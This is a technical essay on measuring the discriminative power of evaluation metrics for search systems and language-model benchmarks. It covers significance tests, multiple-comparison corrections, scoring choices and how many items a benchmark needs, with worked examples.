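Sakai's first toolkit, BOOTS, tests each pair separately. His later toolkit, Discpower, applies the randomised Tukey HSD to all pairs at once. In *Discpower*, Sakai calls the ASL curve "more informative" than a count at one significance level, and the program writes the p-values to a file for plotting.

When all the pairs are tested together, the p-values are already corrected, so the only line to draw for reading the curve is at 0.05.

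The test also ranks the pairs by gap, largest first, because it compares every gap with the same threshold. Sakai estimates that threshold as the smallest observed gap that was significant, which is too high if no pair lies near the threshold. A better estimate is the gap that only 5% of the shuffles reach. Even then, two models whose true difference equals the threshold will be found significantly different only about half the time.

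The common threshold makes differences between similar models harder to detect. If the threshold is 5 points, the Tukey test won't find a significant difference between the two models that split 20 items 15 to 5, although a paired test does.

### Two metrics whose curves cross

Suppose two metrics score the same outputs of five models. Metric 1 gives the ten p-values from the correction example, and Metric 2 gives a new set.

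| Position | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 0.0003 |
| 3 | 0.0041 | 0.0011 |
| 4 | 0.0060 | 0.0019 |
| 5 | 0.0085 | 0.0044 |
| 6 | 0.0164 | 0.0047 |
| 7 | 0.027 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 0.048 | 0.066 |
| 9 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

At 0.05, Metric 1 separates eight pairs and Metric 2 separates seven. At the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005, Metric 1 separates three and Metric 2 separates six. The better metric therefore depends on the threshold, and also on the correction:

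| Threshold or correction | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, uncorrected | 8 | 7 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 7 | 7 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 5 | 6 |
| Holm | 4 | 7 |
| Bonferroni | 3 | 6 |

Taken alone, the uncorrected count at the conventional threshold of 0.05 favors Metric 1, but the curves show that this result depends on the threshold. Metric 2's curve is lower for the first seven positions, and the curves cross between the seventh and eighth. Among thresholds used in practice, Metric 1 leads only from 0.048 up to 0.066. Metric 2 is the better choice for almost any other purpose.

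Curves from real data can also cross. Sakai compared average precision, which treats all relevant documents alike, with nDCG, which gives more credit for highly relevant ones. On 47 Japanese-language queries, average precision separated 74 of 105 system pairs at the 0.05 level and nDCG separated 68, but at the 0.01 level average precision separated 58 and nDCG separated 61. On the Chinese-language data, average precision separated more pairs than nDCG at both levels, with 77 against 74 at 0.05 and 64 against 59 at 0.01. The crossing may be a real feature of the Japanese data or due to chance.

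Sorting also hides which pair of models each significance level belongs to. Two metrics that each separate seven pairs may separate different ones, or may rank the models in the same pair in opposite orders. The analyst should keep the pair labels and report how many pairs both metrics separate, how many only one separates, and whether the metrics rank any pair in opposite orders.

### How uncertain the count is

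Discriminative power is an estimate from one set of items, so it has sampling error. Papers usually report it without a confidence interval.

The two metrics above show how large the error can be. Suppose every pair's true gap equals the observed gap, and the models answer a new set of the same number of items. The pair with a p-value of 0.048 would be significant at 0.05 about half the time, and the pair with 0.0164 about two-thirds of the time. Summing these probabilities over all ten pairs gives an average count of 6.3 for Metric 1 and 6.8 for Metric 2, which reverses their order. At 0.005, the averages are 3.9 and 4.7, so Metric 2's lead shrinks from three pairs to less than one.

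Pairs that share a model are not independent, so a confidence interval for a proportion should not treat the ten pairs as ten independent trials. For five equally variable models, the sum of the ten gaps has twice the variance it would have if the gaps were independent. For ten models, the variance of the sum is 3.7 times as large as under independence. A McNemar test on the pairs that only one metric separates is invalid for the same reason.

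Resampling the items deals with this dependence, because each draw keeps a whole row of scores together:

1. Draw n items with replacement. Use the same items for every model and both metrics.
2. Compute all the p-values under each metric, apply the chosen correction, and count the separated pairs.
3. Record Metric 1's count minus Metric 2's.
4. Repeat 1,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the recorded differences.

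If the interval includes zero, the items are not enough to tell which metric separates more pairs. Taking the difference within each draw matters because both metrics score the same outputs, so much of the random variation in a draw affects them similarly. A t-test is the practical choice for step 2. With 45 pairs and two metrics, the whole procedure needs 90,000 t-tests, which run quickly, while a bootstrap inside the bootstrap would need 90 million draws.

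The interval is only approximate. A resampled gap includes sampling noise from both the original items and the new draw, so extreme gaps are too common. Two equal models should differ significantly at the 0.05 level on 5% of item sets, but they do so in about 17% of resamples. The resampled counts therefore don't centre on the observed count. This bias partly cancels in the difference between two metrics, which is another reason to compute the interval for that difference rather than for each count.

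Soboroff (2014) found that bootstrap intervals for the average scores of search systems are very reliable, except when a system performs very poorly. This supports resampling items, but the number of significant pairs is harder to bootstrap than an average because it changes by a whole pair whenever a p-value crosses the threshold.

*Rank-Deviation Quality* (2026) avoids the jump by giving each pair of systems a rate instead of a yes or no. For each of 66 pairs, it draws 300 random subsets of 100 queries, runs a randomisation test on each subset, and records how often the difference is significant. It reports the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of these rates, which show how a metric performs on hard pairs as well as easy ones. The average rate would estimate discriminative power on a 100-query benchmark. The method needs a pool with far more queries than each subset, because subsets close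 to the size of the pool are nearly identical, which moves every rate towards 0 or 1 whether or not the result would hold on new queries.

None of these intervals accounts for uncertainty from the choice of models. A simple check is to leave out one model at a time and recompute the share, and a better one is to repeat the comparison on other benchmarks. In *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation*, the metric with the higher average led on four of the five benchmarks, although its lead on one of those four was only three percentage points.

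### Counting intervals that don't overlap

Many benchmark papers count the pairs of models whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning about tables, calls this measure "Separability with Confidence". Its individual datasets separate 38% to 71% of pairs, and the whole benchmark separates 79%. The paper presents the increase as support for using varied datasets, but pooling datasets also adds items, which narrows the intervals whether or not the datasets are varied.

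The count needs only the published intervals, but it does not account for pairing. By Wang's rule of thumb, two equally wide intervals are separate only if the gap between the two scores exceeds 3.92 standard errors of the difference. This is equivalent to a paired test with a threshold of about 0.00009, the Bonferroni threshold for 34 models. With fewer models, requiring separate intervals is stricter than the Bonferroni correction.

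This probably explains a close match between two methods in *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), which tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules. Non-overlapping intervals separated 155 of the 378 pairs, and paired McNemar tests with Holm's correction separated 154. The interval rule does not correct for multiple comparisons, but it is so strict that with 28 models it separates nearly the same number of pairs as the corrected tests.

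Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten coding agents on the same 280 chains of programming requests and published an interval for each agent's completion rate. Only 14 of the 45 pairs of agents have intervals that don't overlap. An uncorrected, unpaired test based on the same intervals finds significant differences between about 20 pairs. A paired test would probably find more, because all ten agents failed certain chains and all ten completed certain others.

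Differences in counts between benchmarks can also have several causes. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) introduced a benchmark in which models answer both who is likely to be chosen and who should be chosen from two equally qualified candidates. Its main metric separated 13 of 15 pairs of models, while accuracy on BBQ, an older benchmark of social bias, separated seven. The authors warn that these counts do not rank the benchmarks, because the two differ in task, units and number of items, and BBQ accuracy was close to its ceiling. Five of the 13 pairs also involve one unusual model, GPT-5.5, and without it the new benchmark separates eight of ten pairs.

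The same results also let us compare two metrics, which is closer to the original purpose of discriminative power. BBQ's bias score, also computed on 1,800 questions, separated none of the 15 model pairs, so accuracy is the more discriminative of the two BBQ metrics for these six models.

### Worst-case interval widths

In *Evaluating Evaluation Measures with Worst-Case Confidence Interval Widths*, Sakai (2017) criticised discriminative power, his own earlier measure. He argued that it describes a metric only at the number of items used, and that it isn't clear a metric with 90% discriminative power should be preferred to one with 80%. He proposed plotting the width of the confidence interval for the difference between any two systems against the number of items.

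For 95% intervals, the width is approximately

width = 2 × 1.96 × √(2σ² / n)

Here σ² is the variance of a system's scores across items, which the analyst estimates from the score matrix. Sakai gives variances of 0.0441 for nDCG and 0.0824 for average precision on one set of web search data. With 50 items, the widths are about 0.16 and 0.23. Average precision would need about 93 items to match nDCG's width.

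The curve extends to any number of items, and the result depends less on the choice of models, because obvious gaps between strong and weak models don't count in a metric's favour. However, the width ignores the size of the gaps. Halving every score under a metric would halve the width without changing any p-value. If the gaps between systems are 1.4 times as large under average precision as under nDCG, the two metrics separate about the same pairs despite their different widths. The formula also treats the two systems' scores as unrelated, so it loses the benefit of pairing.

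### Spread and ties

Some measures don't use a significance test. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* reports a tie rate, the share of item-level comparisons in which two systems get identical scores, alongside discriminative power. A metric with a high tie rate is coarse, but a low tie rate doesn't show that a metric is useful, because adding a random decimal to every score would remove all the ties without helping to distinguish the systems.

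Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, rate benchmarks by a Discriminability Score:

DS = (standard deviation of the models' scores / their mean) × √(share of pairs more than 2 points apart)

The paper describes this as reflecting the statistical significance of pairwise differences, but the formula doesn't include the number of items or any estimate of noise. The 2-point cut-off is the same for a benchmark of 30 items as for one of 10,000.

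Its top-rated mathematics benchmarks include AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. One problem is worth 3.3 points, so every pair of models that isn't tied passes the cut-off, which is 51 of the 55 pairs. An exact McNemar test can't give a p-value below 0.05 unless one model gets at least six more problems right than the other. Only 20 pairs have a gap that large, so at most 20 could be significant, even without a correction.

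MATH-500 has 500 problems, and 48 of its 55 pairs pass the cut-off. By Wang's rule of thumb, a gap of about 4 points is significant on a benchmark of that size, which would separate roughly 43 pairs. MATH-500 separates at least twice as many pairs as AIME 2024, yet its Discriminability Score is 0.16, compared with 0.74 for AIME. Nearly all of the difference comes from dividing by the mean score, which is 71% on MATH-500 and 19% on AIME. The standard deviation of the models' scores is similar on both, about 12 points on MATH-500 and 15 on AIME, so AIME gets the higher Discriminability Score mainly because it is harder.

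## Why one metric separates more pairs than another

When two metrics score the same answers from the same models, the paired t-test's formula explains why one separates more pairs. With D̄ as the mean paired difference, s as the standard deviation and n as the number of items, it can be written as

t = √n × (D̄ / s)

Both metrics have the same n, so the one with the larger ratio D̄/s gives the larger t and the smaller p-value. A wider mean gap between two models, D̄, helps only if the standard deviation of the differences, s, grows by a smaller proportion.

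Suppose two models answer 300 items. One metric gives partial credit, and the other marks each answer pass or fail.

| Metric | Gap | Standard deviation | Ratio | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.160 | 2.77 | 0.006 |
| Pass/fail | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.111 | 1.92 | 0.054 |

The gap between the models is wider under pass/fail scoring, but it is significant at the 0.05 level only under partial credit. Pass/fail scoring would need about twice as many items to reach the same z-score.

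Rescaling a metric does not change the ratio, because it multiplies the gap and the standard deviation by the same number. Random grading errors lower the ratio. If each partial-credit score in the example had an additional, independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, s would rise from 0.25 to 0.38 and z would fall to 1.84, slightly below the pass/fail result.

A higher ratio adds to discriminative power only for pairs near the significance threshold, since the other pairs come out the same either way.

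### Strict scoring and partial credit

Many benchmark items have several parts, and a strict metric gives credit only if every part is right. In *PlotChain* (Ravishankara, 2026), a benchmark in which models read numbers off engineering plots, items usually require several numbers. Ravishankara therefore calls strict scoring "more discriminative" than the share of numbers read correctly.

Strict scoring does widen gaps. Suppose each item has ten independent checks, and model A passes each one with probability 0.98 and model B with probability 0.95. Under partial credit, the score is the share of checks passed, and the variance of one model's score is p(1 − p)/10:

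gap = 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03

s = √((0.0196 + 0.0475) / 10) = 0.082

ratio = 0.03 / 0.082 = 0.37

Under strict scoring, A passes an item with probability 0.98¹⁰ = 0.817 and B with probability 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599:

gap = 0.817 − 0.599 = 0.218

s = √(0.149 + 0.240) = 0.624

ratio = 0.218 / 0.624 = 0.35

Strict scoring widens the gap between the two models from 3 points to about 22, but it increases the standard deviation by a slightly larger factor, so it is marginally worse at separating them. How much worse depends on how often the models fail a check.

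| Checks passed by A and B | Gap, partial credit | Gap, strict | Ratio, partial credit | Ratio, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% and 99% | 0.5 points | 4.7 points | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 98% and 95% | 3 points | 21.8 points | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 90% and 80% | 10 points | 24.1 points | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 60% and 50% | 10 points | 0.5 points | 0.45 | 0.06 |

Strict scoring ignores how many checks an answer failed. This discards almost no information when most failing answers fail only one check, as in the top row, but a lot when most answers fail several. In the bottom row, both models fail nearly every item, so strict scoring hardly separates them.

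Checks on the same answer are rarely independent. A model that misunderstands the question may fail most of them. If the results of any two checks on an answer have correlation ρ, the variance of the partial-credit score is 1 + 9ρ times what it would be if the checks were independent. The effect on strict scores depends on how the correlation arises, so the figures below assume that a model's chance of passing a check varies from item to item according to a beta distribution.

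| Correlation between checks | Ratio, partial credit | Ratio, strict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A correlation of only 0.02 between checks cancels the advantage of partial credit, and above that strict scoring is better. Partial credit deducts nine times as much for an answer that fails nine checks as for one that fails a single check, so a few very bad answers add a lot of variance, whereas strict scoring deducts the same amount for both. When the correlation is 1, every answer passes all ten checks or none, so the two metrics are identical.

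Neither kind of scoring is better in general, so PlotChain has to be judged on its own data. It has 450 items, 30 for each of 15 kinds of plot, and Ravishankara tested four models on them.

| Model | Share of final numbers right | All final numbers right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.7% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 32.4% |

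With McNemar's exact test and Holm's correction, the strict score separates five of the six pairs. The exception is Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, with a p-value of 0.081. Ravishankara reports significance only for the strict score. The partial-credit score would separate more pairs only if it separated all six.

The published figures suggest that partial-credit scoring wouldn't separate these two models better than strict scoring. The strict gap is 3.6 points, and its confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 41 points, so the ratio of gap to standard deviation is 0.088. The partial-credit gap is 1.4 points, so its standard deviation would have to be below 16 points to give a better ratio. But on roughly 75 items, only one of the two models got every number right. Most items ask for two final numbers, and on those the models' partial-credit scores must differ by at least half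 the item's credit. If all 75 items were like this, they alone would give a standard deviation of about 20 points, which is too high. Ravishankara is therefore probably right about this benchmark, although asking for several numbers per item isn't enough to make strict scoring more discriminative.

### Ties and ceilings

McNemar's test ignores items on which two models tie, and these items also have almost no effect on the t-value when the gap between the models is small. Ties reduce a metric's power when a finer metric would have shown a consistent difference on the same items.

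In PlotChain, all four models read every resistor plot correctly, so they tie on those 30 items under any scoring rule. No model got all the numbers right on any of the 30 bandpass filter plots, so they also tie there under strict scoring. But they read between 7% and 23% of the individual numbers correctly, so these items still provide some information under partial credit.

In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) counted the ties among 12 models on IndiaFinBench, a benchmark of 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. An item that k models answer correctly distinguishes k(12 − k) of the 66 pairs of models, because each model that was right differs from each that was wrong. The maximum is 36 pairs, reached when six models are right. All 12 models were right on 143 items and all were wrong on five, so 148 items (36%) distinguish no pairs. The 134 items that between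 four and nine models got right account for 69% of the pairwise disagreements.

An item that 11 models get right still distinguishes 11 pairs, though it may look too easy to be useful. In an earlier draft, Pall mistakenly grouped such items with those that every model answered correctly.

Ceilings cause a related loss. Near the top of the scale, most items are tied and the remaining differences rest on a few errors. Suppose the quality of each answer varies normally, with the same spread for both models, and a pass/fail metric passes every answer above some mark. If the two models' answers are independent and the true difference in quality is small, the pass/fail ratio is always lower than the ratio for the quality scores themselves. The loss depends on how many answers pass:

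| Answers that pass | Pass/fail ratio as a share of the full ratio |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 95% | 47% |
| 99% | 27% |

A pass mark that half the answers reach reduces the ratio relatively little. One that 95% reach cuts it by more than half, so the benchmark would need over four times as many items to compensate. One that very few answers reach has the same effect.

In Pall's data, changing only the scoring rule created a ceiling. Under string matching, which compares the text of an answer with a reference, the 12 models scored between 75.1% and 89.7%. A more lenient rule also accepted any answer that another language model judged correct. This raised the scores to between 94.1% and 98.0% and narrowed their range from 14.5 points to 3.9.

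Under the lenient rule, z-values fall less than the range of scores does, because the standard deviation of the difference falls too. Under string matching, the best and worst models were right on 364 and 305 items. If they made no errors on the same items, they disagreed on 143, and z = 59/√143 = 4.9. Under the lenient rule, the best and worst were right on 398 and 382, which gives z = 16/√32 = 2.8 on the same assumption. Shared errors would raise both values. The gap is less than a third of what it was under string matching, but z is still more than half. The Bonferroni threshold for 66 pairs is a z of about 3.4, so the drop could still determine whether the test separates the best model from the worst.

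The lenient rule also changed the ranking, moving the last-placed model into a tie for first, so discriminative power alone isn't enough to choose between these two rules.

### How much of the output a metric uses

A search engine returns a long ranked list, and metrics differ in how far down it they look. Webber and colleagues investigated why one metric, nDCG, kept coming out as the most discriminative in earlier studies. They compared it with four others, counting each document as relevant or not:

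- Precision at 10 is the share of the first ten documents that are relevant.
- Rank-biased precision (RBP) gives each position a fixed fraction p of the weight of the one above. With p = 0.8, the first ten positions carry 89% of the weight. With p = 0.95, they carry 40%.
- Average precision takes the precision at the position of each relevant document and averages these values. Relevant documents that the system misses count as zero.
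- nDCG divides the credit for each relevant document by the logarithm of its position, adds up the results and divides the total by the best possible total for that query.

Average precision and nDCG were computed over the first 1,000 documents. The table gives the percentage of system pairs that each metric separated on five TREC collections, using uncorrected paired t-tests at the 0.05 level.

| Metric | TREC 5 | TREC 8 | Web 2001 | Robust 2004 | Terabyte 2005 | Mean |
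|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 10 | 62.8 | 64.5 | 59.4 | 51.6 | 55.5 | 58.8 |
| RBP, p = 0.8 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 60.2 | 51.7 | 56.2 | 59.5 |
| RBP, p = 0.95 | 66.1 | 69.1 | 62.7 | 59.8 | 65.8 | 64.7 |
| Average precision | 63.8 | 72.5 | 62.7 | 68.0 | 74.8 | 68.3 |
| nDCG | 69.3 | 71.8 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 76.2 | 70.4 |

On average, nDCG separated 70% of pairs and precision at 10 separated 59%. The difference ranged from 6.5 points on TREC 5 to 20.7 on the Terabyte collection. Average precision separated more pairs than nDCG on two of the five collections.

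Webber and colleagues considered three explanations for nDCG's discriminative power: it includes results from deeper in the list, it adjusts scores for each query, or it benefits from a flaw in how the collections are built. To test these, they varied the depth of several metrics on TREC 8.

Evaluation depth had the largest effect on how many pairs a metric separated. At a depth of 100, the weakest metric tested was recall (the share of the known relevant documents that a system finds), which separated 67.6% of pairs. The strongest was a version of average precision that standardises the scores on each query, at 71.6%. At a depth of 10, these figures fell to 60.3% and 66.0%. Of the 8,256 pairs, choosing the best metric over the worst at depth 100 separates about 330 more, while extending recall from depth 10 to depth 100 separates about 600 more. When Webber and colleagues gave all the metrics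 a similar effective depth, nDCG lost most of its lead over precision and RBP and kept only a slight advantage.

Evaluating a ranking to a greater depth makes the score depend less on the position of any one document. The gain is far smaller than it would be if each document were an independent check on the system. One system may really be better on some queries and worse on others, and greater depth doesn't remove that variation.

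The same metric can also rank systems differently at different depths. On TREC 8, nDCG at depth 10 ranked the systems almost exactly as RBP with p = 0.8 did, and quite differently from nDCG at depth 1,000. Evidence that nDCG is discriminative at depth 1,000 therefore doesn't justify using it at depth 10.

### Scaling each item differently

The second explanation was normalisation, which rescales the scores on each query. This changes the ratio of the mean difference to the standard deviation only if the scaling factor varies between queries. Suppose a metric shrinks the differences on half the queries to a fifth of their size. The mean difference falls by 40%, but the standard deviation falls by only about 28%, because it depends more on the large differences that remain, so the ratio falls by about 17%.

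Average precision can shrink the differences between systems on queries with many relevant documents, because it divides by the number of known relevant documents even when that number is larger than the evaluation depth. If a query has 100 relevant documents and only the top ten results are evaluated, a perfect list scores just 0.1. Scores on queries with few relevant documents can still range from 0 to 1. In TREC 8, 20 of the 50 queries have more than 100 relevant documents.

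One perverse consequence is that the metric separates fewer pairs when assessors judge more documents, because they find more relevant ones and the divisor grows. Webber and colleagues recommend dividing by the depth instead whenever the depth is smaller than the number of relevant documents. This version never separated fewer pairs than the standard one at the same depth. Apart from this fix, normalisation seemed to help slightly, but the evidence was inconclusive.

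The third explanation was that a metric could separate pairs consistently because of which systems resemble one another. Assessors usually judge only the pool, which is the set of documents near the top of at least one participating system's list, and the metrics treat all other documents as irrelevant. TREC commonly pools to depth 100 but evaluates to depth 1,000. Below the pool depth, a system can get credit for a relevant document only if another system ranked it high enough to be judged, so similar systems can raise each other's scores.

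Webber and colleagues scored the systems by nDCG to depth 100 using only the judgements from a depth-10 pool. The resulting ranking had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from the full depth-100 pool (identical rankings have a tau of 1). When they also limited nDCG to depth 10, the correlation fell to 0.86, so scoring beyond the pool depth approximated the full evaluation better than stopping there.

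Some results remain hard to explain. At an evaluation depth of 20, nDCG separated slightly more pairs with fewer judgements: 67.5% with a depth-5 pool, against 66.9% with a depth-20 pool. The difference is tiny, but the same pattern appeared for other metrics and depths. Several of the best systems, which involved manual searching and found unusual documents, also did worse relative to other systems when the evaluation went deeper than the pool. TREC 8 is one of the most thoroughly judged collections, and the effect could be larger on others.

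Webber and colleagues also ranked all the pairs by p-value under each metric to see which were easiest to separate. At depth 10, nDCG and RBP produced nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.96. The correlation between nDCG at depth 10 and nDCG at depth 100 was only 0.76. Changing the depth affected which pairs had small p-values more than changing the metric did.

### Metrics that keep only part of what they see

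Two metrics can score the same documents and still use different amounts of the information in them. In *A Meta-Evaluation of C/W/L/A Metrics*, Chen and Sakai (2023) studied a framework that builds a search metric from a browsing model, which gives the probability that a user stops at each position, and an aggregation rule, which turns the documents seen so far into a score. They combined six browsing models with up to seven aggregation rules and tested the resulting metrics on two collections, one with 39 systems and 80 queries and the other with 38 systems and 43 queries. They compared the metrics using the randomised Tukey HSD test and ASL curves.

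The rule that adds up the relevance of every document seen, scaled by the expected number of documents read, was usually among the most discriminative. The rule that keeps only the most relevant document seen was the least discriminative under four of the six browsing models. Chen and Sakai suggest that it did poorly because nothing further down the list can change the score once a user has seen a highly relevant document, so many systems get similar scores.

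Under the browsing model of RBP, a rule that keeps only the last document seen did about as well as the rule that adds up everything. But it was the weakest of all the rules when the user always reads exactly ten documents, because the score then depends on the tenth document alone.

The formula explains the exception. Under RBP, the user stops at position i with probability (1 − p)pⁱ⁻¹, and the metric averages over all the possible stopping points. If rᵢ is the relevance of the document at position i, the expected relevance of the last document is

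(1 − p) × (r₁ + p r₂ + p² r₃ + …)

This is the standard formula for RBP. If the list is not cut off, the two rules are identical and both use every document. A rule's discriminative power therefore depends on what enters the final score, which may not be obvious from the rule's description.

The study also confirms that multiplying a metric by a constant doesn't change its discriminative power. For three of the browsing models, the total relevance of the documents seen is a constant multiple of the scaled total, and Chen and Sakai found that the two versions had identical ASL curves.

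### Language models scored by several metrics

Benchmarks that score the same language models with several metrics usually report the scores as separate abilities, but readers can also use the benchmarks' significance tests to compare the metrics.

In *Assessing the Business Process Modeling Competences of Large Language Models*, Lauer, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2026) asked models to turn 105 written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. They scored each valid diagram on its syntax, on how easy it should be to read and on its similarity to an expert's diagram. They excluded six models that rarely produced a valid file and compared the other 11 using Wilcoxon tests with a Bonferroni correction.

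A wider range of average scores did not help syntax separate more pairs of models. The models' averages spanned 10 points for syntax and less than 5 for readability, but syntax separated 25 of the 55 pairs and readability separated 27. Similarity to the expert's diagram, with a range of 5 points, separated 27 of 53.

A difference of two pairs is too small to rank these metrics. Some of the tests also used up to 405 paired cases, although there were only 105 descriptions, so they seem to have treated the five runs on each description as separate items, which makes the p-values too small. The direction of some results is also unclear. The syntax table lists Qwen2.5 14B as better than Falcon3 10B, although Qwen2.5 14B averaged 80.8% and Falcon3 10B averaged 90.8%. The counts are therefore only a rough guide to how many differences each metric detected.

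Lauer and colleagues conclude that readability has reached a practical ceiling, because no two of the strongest models differed significantly on it. But readability separated about as many pairs of models as the other two metrics did, so any ceiling effect could be limited to the best models.

*CADENGBENCH* (Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera, 2026) tests eight models on computer-aided design with increasingly demanding pass/fail metrics. For the first four metrics in the table, it uses exact McNemar tests on up to 300 parts and applies Holm's correction within each metric. The last column gives the estimated smallest significant gap, assuming that the separated pairs had the largest gaps.

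| What the metric requires | Range of pass rates | Pairs separated, of 28 | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program produces a valid solid part | 13.3–58.0% | 17 | 10.7 points |
| The part also meets its engineering requirements | 5.0–30.0% | 18 | 8.0 points |
| The part responds correctly when a dimension changes | 6.3–41.4% | 16 | 9.8 points |
| An edit to an existing part succeeds without side effects | 59.3–72.3% | 12 | 6.3 points |
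| The part behaves like the reference in a physics simulation | 27.0–46.3% | 0 | None |

Adding the engineering requirements narrowed the range of pass rates from 45 points to 25, but the number of separated pairs rose from 17 to 18. The average pass rate fell from 43% to 18%, which reduced the variance of the scores. By Wang's rule of thumb, the standard deviation of a typical paired difference fell from about 0.49 to 0.38, so smaller gaps became significant.

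The editing metric could detect smaller gaps than any other metric, probably because the models agreed on many items. One simple kind of edit succeeded in 247 of 248 attempts, so nearly every pair tied on those items. The metric still separated only 12 pairs, because the models' pass rates were so close that few gaps were large enough to detect. Neither a small standard deviation nor a wide gap is enough on its own for high discriminative power.

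The physics metric can't be compared with the others in this way, because it had much less data. Only 164 of the parts have a simulation, and each model's score covers only those for which the simulation could compare its output with the reference, which left between 26 and 89 parts per model. The best and worst pass rates were 19.3 points apart, which would easily have been significant under any of the other metrics. But the 95% intervals for these two models extend 11 or 12 points on either side. Treating the two scores as independent gives a p-value of about 0.02, which is above Holm's first threshold of 0.0018 for 28 pairs.

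## Working out how many items are needed

A benchmark with too few items can miss real differences between models under any metric. The number of items needed depends on the gap the analyst wants to detect, the variance of the paired differences, the significance level and the statistical power.

### The formula

Suppose the true gap between two models is δ and the paired differences have a standard deviation of σ. The gap observed on N items then varies around δ with a standard error of σ/√N. At an alpha of 0.05, an observed gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors gives a power of only 50%, because the observed gap falls short of that threshold half the time. For 80% power, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, since a normal variable falls more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 20% of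 the time. The smallest detectable gap is therefore

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ / √N = 2.80 × σ / √N

Solving for N gives the number of items:

N = (2.80 × σ / δ)²

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many items. For a test to have an 80% chance of producing a significant result, the true gap must be larger than the smallest observed gap that counts as significant. For the 62-to-38 pair, with a standard error of 1.99 points, an observed gap of 3.9 points is significant, but the true gap must be at least 5.6 points to give that 80% chance.

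Anany Kotawala works through an example in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. Two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, and their scores have a correlation of 0.30:

σ² = 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40 − 2 × 0.30 × √(0.2275 × 0.24) = 0.3273

N = 7.849 × 0.3273 / 0.05² = 1,028

(7.849 is the square of the unrounded value, which rounds to 2.80.) A correction for multiple comparisons replaces 1.96 with a larger value. The table shows the same example with a Bonferroni correction.

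| Models | Pairs | Value replacing 1.96 | Items for a 5-point gap | Smallest detectable gap on 1,028 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.96 | 1,028 | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 10 | 2.81 | about 1,740 | 6.5 points |
| 10 | 45 | 3.26 | about 2,200 | 7.3 points |
| 20 | 190 | 3.65 | about 2,640 | 8.0 points |
| 100 | 4,950 | 4.42 | about 3,620 | 9.4 points |

With the correction, the number of items needed grows slowly as models are added. Going from ten models to a hundred multiplies the number of pairs by 110 but the number of items by only 1.6. The first few models add the most, and comparing five models already takes 70% more items than comparing two.

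The 80% applies to each pair separately, so the chance of detecting every real difference is lower. *Topic set size design* (Sakai, 2015) calls planning a benchmark around a multiple comparison procedure an open problem, partly because "power" has several meanings for such procedures. It instead offers a method based on ANOVA, which requires almost three times as many items for 100 systems as for 10. This is a faster increase than with a Bonferroni correction because the method assumes the worst case, in which only the best and worst systems differ from the average, and ANOVA is less likely to detect such a difference when there are many systems.

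### Estimating the variance

The analyst needs a value for σ before running the models, and usually takes it from earlier results on a similar benchmark. For right-or-wrong scores, the share of items on which the two models disagree is enough. If that share is d, then σ² is d − δ², which is almost equal to d when the gap is small. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) uses this approximation to compare ways of improving a model's answers about long videos:

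δ = 2.80 × √(d / N)

The smallest detectable gap therefore depends on which two models are compared as well as on the benchmark. In that study, adding evidence to the model's input changed the result on only 2.5% to 7.5% of items, while changing how the model selected video frames affected more. With the same number of items, a 3.0-point gain from added evidence was therefore stronger evidence of a real difference than a 3.5-point gain from frame selection.

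*PolyRoute* applies the formula to its own leaderboard, with a stricter alpha of 0.01. Its five best systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of the 322 test items, so the smallest detectable gap is 3.6 points, but no two of them are more than 2.8 points apart. The approximation is at its limit here, because a gap of 3.6 points would require one system to win every item on which the two disagree. An exact test supports the same conclusion for a typical pair, which disagrees on 12 items. The split must be at least 11 to 1 to be significant, a gap of 3.1 points. Each language has about 26 items, and two systems that disagree on a quarter of them would have to be 34 points apart for the gap to be detectable, so *PolyRoute* doesn't rank systems by language.

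Some benchmark papers publish a single smallest detectable gap for all their models. *MedHELM* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks, averages this gap over pairs of nine models and reports 0.8 points for one benchmark and 8.7 for another. It uses these figures to support the significance of the differences between models, but they show only how large a difference each benchmark could detect, and each pair still needs its own test. The figures also leave out the correction for comparing 36 pairs, which would raise 8.7 points to about 12.5.

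Miller recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point gap takes 969. That example assumes continuous scores with no randomness in the answers, which gives a variance of 1/9. With the variance of 0.327 from Kotawala's right-or-wrong example, detecting the same gap takes about 2,850 questions, so 1,000 is too few for many benchmarks. When no more questions are available, collecting several answers to each one can help. In another of Miller's examples, taking ten answers instead of one to each of 198 questions lowers the smallest detectable gap from about 13 points to 7.5.

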